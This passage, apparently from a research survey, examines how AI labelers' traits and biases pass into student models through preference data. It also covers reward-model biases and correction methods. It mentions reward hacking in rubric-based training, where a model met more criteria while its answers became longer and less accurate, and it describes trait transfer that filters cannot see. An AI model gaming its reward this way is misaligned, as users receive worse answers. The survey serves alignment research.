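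This confirms that the trait part produced the gap between the students, but it is not very surprising, because with $\alpha=0$ both students in a pair receive the same reward and any remaining gap can only be chance. Doubling the trait part was a more demanding test. The account suggests that this should increase the shift, but the shift rose to 0.118 in one combination and fell to 0.045 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

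In another change to the reward, one more relevant to preference labels, the researchers replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order. The shift hardly changed (0.060 instead of 0.073, and 0.095 instead of 0.089), so a trait can pass through a ranking without the exact scores.

### Labelers built on other models

In the main experiment, the labeler was always a copy of the student's own model. When the Qwen model scored the Llama student and the Llama model scored the Qwen student instead, none of the 46 combinations met the threshold. The average shift was 0.002, with an uncertainty range from −0.001 to 0.005, compared with 0.016 when the labeler was a copy of the student's model. Some effect may remain, but it is probably no more than a third of the original.

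These labelers still expressed the trait, but on different lists. Even on the same lists, their trait-related preferences barely correlated with those of the student's own model (0.12 at most). The main thing they had in common was letters in the animals' names.

Larger labelers, with 8 billion parameters, also produced no detected transfer, even when they came from the student's own family. In preference leakage, by contrast, an evaluator can favor a student that is more distantly related to it. The 8B test covered only eight combinations and two labelers, so it was more likely to miss an effect. Still, the pattern agrees with the imitation experiments, in which sharing a starting model mattered more than sharing a brand name.

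*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits carried by selected subsets of preference data reached different student models, so using different models as labeler and student does not rule out every hidden effect in such data.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive labelers

A preference for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer might want to avoid. They told some labelers to love being rude, harsh or persuasive and others to love being polite, gentle or neutral, then compared the students trained with their labels. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 combinations had 40 pairs of runs.

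The table gives the average shift at the end of training, divided by its variation across runs. A positive figure means the student moved in its labeler's direction, and an asterisk marks a result that met the threshold.

| Planted trait | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.57* |
| Harsh | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.95* | +0.62* |
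| Persuasive | +0.10 | +0.51* | +0.42* | −0.41* |

Four combinations ended with a clear shift towards the labeler's trait and two with a clear shift away from it. A seventh, the Qwen student that wrote words for the rude labeler, showed a clear shift earlier in training but not at the end. The three combinations with the weakest match between scores and student showed no transfer at any point, as the account predicts.

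These figures measure how consistent the shift was across runs, so +0.95 does not mean that the student was very harsh. The largest change in the choice implied by the student's answer probabilities was about one percentage point. All the questions were about how the student described itself, such as its reply style. The researchers did not test whether students were ruder to users.

The measures also gave conflicting results. The Qwen student that wrote numbers for the rude labeler became less likely to describe itself as rude in fixed sentences but more likely to choose "rude" when offered both words, so it is hard to say what the student had learned. The animal experiments had already shown that the form of an answer matters, and a broad trait like rudeness can be expressed in many more forms than an animal's name.

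Still, a labeler's disposition affected the student's self-description even though the student had written only strings of made-up words or digits. A filter that searches the training text for rude language would find nothing.

### How close is this to ordinary labeling?

The main results in both studies depend on the probability that the labeler would have written the text. Ordinary labelers judge quality instead, and even the soft labels of Lee and colleagues record the probability that the labeler picks a response, not the probability that it would write it. A labeler can assign a low probability to a response and still judge it better.

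The number lists also differ little in quality. In real preference data, one answer may be correct and another wrong, and such differences should usually outweigh a faint association with cats. Magistrali and colleagues made the association as visible as possible by subtracting the neutral score and keeping only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of five lists.

The two kinds of judgment still overlap, since Wataoka and colleagues found that some labelers favor predictable text. Suppose a labeler's preference score includes 0.1 times a response's log-probability, and its preference for cats raises the log-probability of one response by 0.3. This adds 0.03 to that response's score, so the labeler chooses it 50.7% of the time when everything else is equal. Distinguishing this from an even split would take about 18,000 comparisons. A large dataset could contain such a signal, but whether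 it would move the student towards cats depends on how much of it the student absorbs.

The results apply more directly to training methods that use a model's log-probabilities as the reward, as some newer ones do. They are also most relevant when the labeler and student are the same model. If the two share an odd preference, a developer would first have to rule out that both inherited it from their base model.

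The students had between 1 and 7 billion parameters and learned simple traits from artificial text. Neither study tested larger models, which might separate quality from association more cleanly or pick up fainter patterns.

### Groups of human raters

People differ in their leanings too, so researchers can also look for a group's imprint without planting a trait. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. The participants rated chatbot responses on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then used DPO to train separate students on different groups' ratings, with the same number of ratings per group, and repeated this with seven models.

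Students trained on ratings from liberal participants scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative participants. On the same measure, students trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, students trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. In each case, the group that had judged the original responses more critically produced the student with the better score. Men, for instance, rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did.

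Participants within each group only partly agreed on toxicity, with agreement ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each participant rated only five of the 1,761 items, so two groups may have rated different responses, and those differences could explain part of the gap between students.

Toxicity fell by about 53% more when Ali and colleagues kept every rating instead of reducing disagreements to a majority vote. A developer could therefore change the student considerably by processing the same raters' judgments differently.

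This imprint is more ordinary than those in the planted-trait experiments, because the researchers measured the same thing the raters had judged, toxicity. A comparable test with human labelers would train student models on two groups' labels for neutral conversations, then ask the students about a subject on which the groups disagree, such as religion or immigration. There is reason to expect less hidden transfer from people than from a copy of the student, because a person shares no weights with the student. Any such trait would have to pass through features that affect both people and models, much as the letters of an animal's name did for labelers from different model families.

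## Biases found in reward models and released systems

The planted-trait experiments started with a known labeler and looked for that labeler's trait in the student. Researchers auditing a reward model or a released system instead measure its biases and then try to work out where they came from.

### Lists, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured how preference models react to five features: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions in a pair were therefore GPT-4o's text and differed mainly in that feature. In one example, a plain answer about exercise mentioned healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version used "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and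 the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, and with those of three chat models acting as judges.

The preference models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, averaged over the five features.

The reward models' 89.5% preference for structured versions is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because people preferred those versions about as often. The models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, so choosing at random would have matched people's preferences better. The result for length is harder to interpret because the annotators agreed with each other at a rate close to chance.

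The chat models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Developers often use chat models like these as labelers, so the chat models' results are more directly relevant to AI labels than the reward models' results.

To find the source of the reward models' biases, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data, an open collection by the company Skywork. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers conclude that reward models turn small imbalances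 in the data into shortcuts.

A small imbalance is enough to produce a lopsided test result. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18 points. If two responses are otherwise equal, the one with the bonus always scores higher, so a reward model that has learned only a slight preference for jargon could choose it in 100% of such pairs. The test measures how often the response with a given feature scores higher, but not by how much.

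### Who wrote those labels?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes the choices in the Skywork data as human. The dataset's developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the source of every part, and most of the labels came from AI models:

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Who labeled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six models | People |
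| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM, a reward model |

AI models therefore labeled 83% of the pairs. The audited reward models used a later version with about 77,000 pairs. If Skywork made that version only by removing pairs, AI models labeled at least 82% of it. In WildGuardMix, which counts toward the human share, a rule turned labels of "harmful" and "refusal" into preferences. It ranked a refusal above an answer if the prompt was harmful and below it if the prompt was harmless. Only in HelpSteer2, 9% of the total, did people rate the quality of responses.

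The imbalance towards lists thus occurs mostly in AI-labeled data, unless the 2,500 pairs were an unusual sample. But this doesn't prove that the main labeler, ArmoRM, scored responses higher for containing lists. ArmoRM scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair. If better answers tended to contain lists, the same imbalance would appear even if formatting had no effect on the scores.

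A separate test supports this possibility. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) took responses that contained a particular format, removed it, and had preference models choose between the two versions. The table gives the percentage of 200 pairs in which each model chose the version with the format, counting ties as half.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
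|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX, an open reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 |

ArmoRM showed no preference for lists but almost always chose bold text. It may have favored lists in the Skywork data because of their bold headings or their content.

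### UltraFeedback and the models trained on it

The last row of the table shows Zephyr-7B-beta, a released chat model trained on AI labels from a version of UltraFeedback. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a random choice among the other three became the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues measured Zephyr's preferences by how much its training had raised the probability of each response. Zephyr was neutral on lists and leaned against bold text and emojis. These results differ from GPT-4's in the first row, so GPT-4's formatting preferences did not pass to Zephyr intact.

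Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's scoring method limited the bias because GPT-4 rated qualities such as honesty separately, which reduced formatting's influence on the average. The scarcity of bold text probably helped too. Fewer than 2% of the responses contained any, so GPT-4 rarely had to choose between a bold response and a plain one. The table also reports results for GPT-4 Turbo, a later model than the one that labeled UltraFeedback.

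Length shows a similar pattern. Preferred responses were on average 13% longer than rejected ones in the AI-labeled UltraFeedback dataset, 20% longer in human votes from Chatbot Arena, and 36% longer in GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. These datasets contain different responses, so the figures can't be used to rank the labelers, but they show that AI-labeled data doesn't always favor length more than human-labeled data does. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible length difference between preferred and rejected responses, whether GPT-3.5-Turbo or people ranked them. One small model wrote all of those responses, so there may have been little variation in length to reward.

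UltraFeedback has low bias, but adding a few biased pairs can make a reward model trained on it favor lists. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing a list, then added a few in which the version with a list always won. The reward model chose lists 51% of the time without the added pairs, 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and 77.5% at 0.7% (at most about 500). Real labels are not this consistent, but those from a labeler with a strong preference for a rare format would come close.

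The researchers then used their reward models to train student models. The students used bold text and lists more often after training, even when the reward model had been trained on the filtered data. Repeated rounds of DPO, or training with PPO, increased both more than a single round of DPO did. This fits the theoretical account of how training magnifies a small bias.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that three students judged 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback itself. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, and with the majority 68.6% of the time. That is a respectable result given that ties were allowed, but overall agreement is weak evidence about particular biases.

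In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open preference datasets with the FsfairX reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, FsfairX scored the preferred response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers treat FsfairX as an independent check, but Zhang and colleagues report that its training data included UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and that it chose bold text 95.5% of the time in their test. So when FsfairX disagrees with a label, either could be wrong.

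An audit can also look inside the trained model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained small add-ons for two Gemma 2 models on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM's labels. The add-ons could only turn up or down the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that researchers can often name, such as "code syntax" or "flattery". They increased the share of active features that concern style and formatting by 155% in the 2-billion-parameter model and 256% in the 9-billion-parameter model, and reduced the share that concern ethics, safety and honesty by 44% and 54% respectively.

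The add-on fitted the labels largely through style. When the researchers switched off the style changes in the smaller model, the training loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off the changes to ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. The gap was narrower in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 and 2.67, respectively.

Ordinary training may fit the same labels differently. The larger model's score on school math fell from 75.7% to zero with the add-on, whereas a fully trained version scored 77.8%. Ferrao and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment with human labels, which might reward style just as much.

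### Values that came with the base model

Zhang and colleagues' filtered data contained no bold text, yet the reward model trained on them still chose bold text 57.5% of the time. That is only slightly above chance, but it suggests that some of a reward model's biases were present before it was trained on preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of this.

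Researchers studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Since a reward model can score any text, they posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work with the same method had found that one Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model by the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

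The researchers measured the difference using a list of words that experts had sorted into agency (individual goals, such as "success" or "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" or "friends"). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. When asked for the greatest, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

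The chat versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same direction when the researchers looked at the probabilities they gave these words, and so did the pre-trained versions. To compare two chat models over a whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues gave each token the score

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

where $p$ is its probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The difference of logarithms is the kind of ratio that DPO uses as a score. Without the weight in front, tokens that neither model would ever produce could dominate. A token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log difference of 6.9, but its weighted score is only about 0.000003. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and the gap generally widened with model size.

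Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. Tests for an imprint usually do the opposite, training the same model on different labels. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference between the two models narrowed early in training but leveled off about a third of the way through, without closing.

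In further runs, the researchers used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to weaken the inherited gap substantially. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models by other researchers still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the underlying language model.

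An auditor might find that a Gemma-based reward model trained on AI labels gives higher scores to answers about love and friendship than a Llama-based one trained on human labels. On this evidence, the same difference could appear even if both models had been trained on identical labels, so the finding would not show that AI labelers favor such answers.

The scores changed during training, and more data changed them further, so the study does not show that labels have no effect on values. It tested one-word answers, and a reward model may score "freedom" differently in a full response. The training runs started from chat models that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so part of the persistent gap could come from older labels. However, the pre-trained versions showed the same leanings, so older labels are unlikely to explain all of it.

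An AI labeler may pass on biases from its own base model. For example, ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 8B, so its preference labels may carry some biases from Llama's pre-training into a dataset that developers then use to train Gemma.

### Dialect and politics

Audits have found dialect biases in reward models but cannot yet connect them to AI-written labels. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with versions in mainstream white American English. Reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on the African American Language texts and often gave them lower scores. They also favored replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language.

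*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found less uniform bias across ten reward models. Eight had a significant average bias for or against African American English, but every model's preference changed direction depending on the topic. Among the models from the research institute Ai2, the average gap was 0.41 points in favor of standard English with the base version of Llama 8B, and 0.19 points in favor of African American English with the instruction-tuned version. A bias inherited unchanged from the base model cannot explain that reversal. Neither study compared reward models that differed only in whether their training labels came from humans or AI.

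*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested three open reward models, including UltraRM from the UltraFeedback project, and all gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. It also trained new reward models only on datasets of true and false statements, after removing explicitly political content. These favored left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. A political lean can therefore arise without any human or AI labeling political preferences.

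*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counted political documents in the training data of OLMo 2. In the preference data, 1.8% of documents leaned left and 0.29% leaned right, a ratio of about six to one. The ratio was just under three to one in the pre-training data and about twelve to one in the fine-tuning data. When both responses in a pair lean left, the label doesn't favor either side, so an audit of labels would have to count which side was preferred when the two responses differed in political leaning.

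*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared an earlier OLMo model's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with its training data. It found no significant correlation with UltraFeedback, which the model's developers used for preference training. But UltraFeedback contained relevant text for only ten of the cases, so the test could easily have missed a connection. Any influence on the other 22 would have had to come through labels on unrelated subjects.

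### What developers disclose

These audits depend on developers publishing their data. According to Djuhera and colleagues, most frontier models are released without their preference pairs, often because of licensing or intellectual property restrictions. Even a published total may not separate human labels from AI ones. Skywork's paper describes another company's reward model, InternLM2-Reward, as trained on 2.4 million "human-annotated and AI-generated" samples, without giving the proportion of each.

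Skywork's paper reports that its labeler, ArmoRM, often gave higher scores to responses by Llama 3 8B than to those by two 70B models. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM, subtracted 0.1 from the 8B model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70B model, and used the adjusted scores to decide which pairs to keep. Only 42 pairs from the 8B model made it into the final dataset. The data was therefore shaped by the developers' belief that larger models write better responses as well as by ArmoRM's scores, and no one could have guessed this from the finished reward model.

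For Tülu 3 and Zephyr, the labeler is at least publicly known. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI also described side effects, but it had no matching model trained on human labels, so it could not show whether the AI labels caused them.

Research on rubrics suggests side effects that developers could report for newer methods. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, while 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding something. During training, the share of criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The analysis is correlational, so the imbalance in the rubrics may not have caused these changes.

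The measured size of a side effect can depend on which model is the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training raised a model's coverage of the rubric by 17.7 points and lowered its score on physicians' criteria by 8.2, as measured by a judge from the same family as the training reward. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an outside judge, coverage rose by only 5.5 points and the score on physicians' criteria fell by 28.1. A developer using only the related judge would have reported less than a third of the loss measured by the outside judge.

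### When the training data are secret

Suppose a company releases a chat model without describing how it was trained, and the model uses lists in 60% of its answers. The habit could come from AI labels, human labels, the text used for fine-tuning, or instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Outsiders cannot identify the cause by counting lists. Even if the model's style matched GPT-4's preferences, it might have learned that style by imitating GPT-4's text rather than from its labels.

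Access to the reward model would help, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, and the data alone may not show whether a feature such as length is valuable in itself or merely common in good answers. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether developers have removed a bias or it has moved to another feature. In their experiment, a penalty on length made answers shorter but also more overconfident. An auditor therefore has to examine what the student writes after training and check for other biases besides the expected one.

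Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training would help show where the habit came from. If the company's model had used lists in 58% of its answers beforehand, preference training could account for little of the habit. If it had used them in 20%, preference training would be the likely source, but the auditor would still need the compared responses to know whether the labeler favored lists or favored good answers that happened to contain them. To attribute the habit to an AI labeler in particular, the auditor would also need a second model trained on human labels for the same pairs.

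## Attempts to reduce the imprint

A developer can try to reduce a bias without knowing where it came from. Remedies change how the labeler judges, what the training data contain, or who supplies the labels. Many tests of these remedies check only the labels or the reward model, without training a student model. Training can magnify a bias that is barely visible in the labels, so a remedy that reduces bias in the labels may not reduce it in the student.

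### Changing how the labeler judges

Li and colleagues tested five ways to make GPT-4 judge more fairly, using response pairs that people had already compared. One response in each pair, the target, came from GPT-4 or a related model. Their measure, error bias, compares two kinds of mistake:

$$\text{error bias}=\frac{\text{GPT-4 chose the target, people the other}}{\text{people chose the other}}-\frac{\text{GPT-4 chose the other, people the target}}{\text{people chose the target}}$$

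Suppose people preferred the target in 100 pairs and the other response in another 100. If GPT-4 wrongly chose the target 30 times and wrongly chose the other response 12 times, its error bias is 18 points.

| Remedy | What it changes | Error bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 |
| Prompting | The instructions warn against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Reasoning | GPT-4 reasons step by step before its verdict | 15.6 |
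| Paraphrasing | Rewording makes the text less familiar to GPT-4 | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration | One adjustment applies to every pair | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | The adjustment depends on the kind of pair | 7.3 |

Neither telling GPT-4 to be impartial nor paraphrasing reduced the imprint. Reasoning helped slightly, which is consistent with its mixed results in reducing self-preference. Li and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for these results, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

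Both kinds of calibration use held-out pairs to estimate GPT-4's bias before correcting its verdicts on the rest. Auto-calibration makes a single estimate from the probabilities GPT-4 gives each choice. It may have backfired because those probabilities reflect quality as well as bias. If the target was usually the worse response in the held-out pairs, GPT-4 would rightly favor the other response, and an adjustment that evened out its verdicts would push it towards the target. Contextual calibration instead estimates the bias from held-out pairs similar to the one GPT-4 is judging. To use it, a developer needs such pairs for every kind of prompt and must know which responses came from a related model.

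A low error bias does not necessarily mean good labels, since a labeler that flipped a coin would make both kinds of mistake half the time and score zero. The measure is also equivalent to the one that Wataoka and colleagues used for self-preference, so it too can show bias where there is none if one side's responses are usually better. The paper describes the test pairs in two ways, and in one of them GPT-4's own responses compete with those of weaker models trained on GPT text. If that description is right, the measure could show such false bias, and the test would measure self-preference rather than preference leakage.

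The test covered only verdicts. Lee and colleagues trained two students with different labeling prompts, and their results show that instructions can change a student, but not that they can remove a particular bias.

### Adding counterexamples

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested a remedy that changes the training data. The researchers looked for pairs in the Skywork data in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the original preferred response stayed preferred. The new pair has jargon only in the rejected response and needs no new label.

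A few such pairs can offset a small imbalance. Jargon had a 54.4% win rate in the Skywork data, so the response with jargon would win 544 of 1,000 pairs in which only one response had any. Adding 88 counterexamples would bring that rate down to 50%. The researchers fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 counterexamples per feature, plus 250 ordinary pairs for structure and for jargon, and then repeated their earlier test. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% ranges in brackets.

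| Feature | Change in how often the model chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

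The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. Disagreement may have risen for structure and flattery. The reward models had not favored either feature more than people did, so counterexamples, which always push against a feature, moved them away from human preferences. A developer has to know how much people like a feature to know when to stop pushing against it.

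The researchers also combined 500 counterexamples each for length, jargon and vagueness. The reward models then chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate of 20.9%. The average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks better responses higher, fell by only about 0.9%. Counterexamples for a single feature left that score essentially unchanged.

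GPT-4o added the features to both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same instructions. The reward models may therefore have learned to reject GPT-4o's version of jargon, and could still reward naturally occurring jargon. The researchers did not train students with the corrected reward models, and they acknowledge that RewardBench is only a coarse guide to how useful a reward model is.

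### Panels of labelers

Another option is to combine several labelers from different companies. Suppose labeler $k$ gives a response the score

$$r_k=q+s+u_k$$

where $q$ is the response's quality, $s$ is a bias that all the labelers share, and $u_k$ is a bias peculiar to labeler $k$. The average score of $K$ labelers is

$$\bar r=q+s+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k$$

Adding labelers to the panel shrinks the last term if their individual biases point in different directions, but it does not change the shared bias $s$.

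A panel of labelers should therefore help against family preference. Awuni and colleagues measured a 6.7-point advantage, which averaging across one related and two unrelated labelers would reduce to about 2.2 points. Opposite biases can cancel completely, as they did when Kim and Choi rewarded both students in a pair with the average of the two labelers' scores.

Flattery is harder to reduce by averaging the verdicts of different models. The three chat models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored flattering answers far more than people did, even though they come from three different companies, so averaging their verdicts would preserve that preference.

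A majority vote could make it stronger. If three labelers each choose the flattering answer 80% of the time, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority chooses it with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2\approx0.90$$

If five labelers each favor the same kind of answer 80% of the time and vote independently, their majority vote favors it 94% of the time. If they always voted alike, the figure would remain at 80%. In either case, their agreement would look like confidence in the answer's quality. Labelers from different companies may share such tastes because they learned from similar text or similar human preferences.

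### Sending some pairs to a better judge

A developer can also use a cheap labeler for most pairs and send the rest to people or a more expensive model. Xu and colleagues designed their method to send difficult pairs to people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes a version without people, in which a fast reward model handles the comparisons where its uncertainty is low and a slower AI judge that can reason handles the others. According to the paper, such judges perform better on unfamiliar material but are too expensive to use for every comparison during training.

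Sending only uncertain pairs to the stronger judge works best against errors that the cheap labeler is unsure about, but a consistent bias can make the labeler confident in a wrong answer. If it gives a flattering but worse answer a 90% chance of being better, a rule that sends on only pairs between 40% and 60% will leave that error uncorrected. The stronger judge may also share the bias, as the three chat models did with flattery. To catch confident mistakes, a developer needs to send people a random sample of all pairs.

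### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Random human labels can also correct the AI labels that nobody checks. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, has the AI labeler judge a large set of pairs, plus a small set that people have also judged. The small set shows how far the labeler's choices differ from people's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which in simpler notation is

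$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar g_N+\left(\bar z_n-\lambda\,\bar g_n\right)$$

Here $\bar g_N$ is the labeler's average on the large set, $\bar g_n$ is its average on the small set, and $\bar z_n$ is the human average on the small set. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the AI labels. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average, even if the labeler is biased.

In the earlier illustration of length bias, people preferred the short answer 60% of the time and the AI labeler preferred it 45% of the time. Mixing in some human labels barely helped. With $\lambda=1$, the correction adds the 15-point difference found in the small set to the labeler's 45%, which gives 60%.

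The corrected estimate is much less precise than you would expect from the number of AI labels. Suppose the small set has 500 pairs and the labeler agrees with people on 75% of them. The human labels alone give a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. Adding unlimited AI labels reduces it to 4.2 points with $\lambda=1$, and to 3.6 points with the best value of $\lambda$, about 0.53. Roughly 700 human labels alone would also give a margin of 3.6 points, so in this example unlimited AI labels add as much precision as about 200 more human ones.

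Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that this limit applies to training as well. Unless the AI and human training signals are perfectly correlated, the error of an unbiased correction depends on the number of human labels, and more AI labels cannot reduce it below a certain floor. Their solution is to correct only part of the bias. With very many AI labels, the best share to correct is

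$$a^{*}=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where $B$ is the labeler's bias, $n$ the number of human labels, and $S/n$ the variance of the fully corrected estimate. In the example with a 15-point bias, the best choice is to correct about 98% of it. If the bias were only 2 points and everything else stayed the same, the best share would be 54%. The typical error would then be 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 after full correction and 2.0 without any.

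This trade-off is good for accuracy but less good for reducing an imprint, because in the second case 0.9 points of the labeler's bias remain, always in the same direction, and training could magnify them. Frankel and colleagues estimate the quantities in the formula during training and report better results than earlier correction methods when human labels are scarce. Their largest DPO experiment fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 produced that dataset's original labels, so if the researchers used those as the trusted labels, the experiment corrected one AI's labels towards another's.

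Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to DPO. They calculate the usual loss with the AI labels, then subtract an estimate of the error those labels cause:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI pairs}}\ell(\hat z)-\frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}}w\,\big[\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ the AI label and $z$ the human one. The weight $w$ allows the human-labeled pairs to come from a different model than the AI-labeled pairs. It is higher for responses that the model behind the AI-labeled pairs would have been more likely to write.

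These weights can become extreme for long responses. If one model gives every token in a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the other model, the ratio for the whole response is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. Capping the weights prevents this but leaves some of the bias uncorrected.

Xia and colleagues report that their corrected students came close to students trained entirely on human labels. Few of the other remedies have evidence from trained students, but this result applies to another labeler only if that labeler's errors resemble those in the tests.

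The guarantees behind these corrections depend on several assumptions:

- The human labels express the preferences that the developer wants. If the annotators like flattery, the correction will restore it.
- The AI labeler judges both sets of pairs in the same way.
- Both sets contain the same mix of prompts and responses, or the developer can estimate how the mixes differ. No weight can make up for a kind of response missing from the human-labeled set.
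- The choice of pairs for human labeling does not depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume this, though newer ones relax it.

The last assumption conflicts with sending people only the difficult pairs. Suppose the labeler is uncertain about 10% of pairs and has a bias of 25 points on those and 5 points on the rest. Its average bias is 7 points. A developer who measured the bias only on the uncertain pairs would subtract 25 points instead of 7.

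Xia and colleagues' version of DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Their second method estimates people's preferences directly and avoids this assumption.

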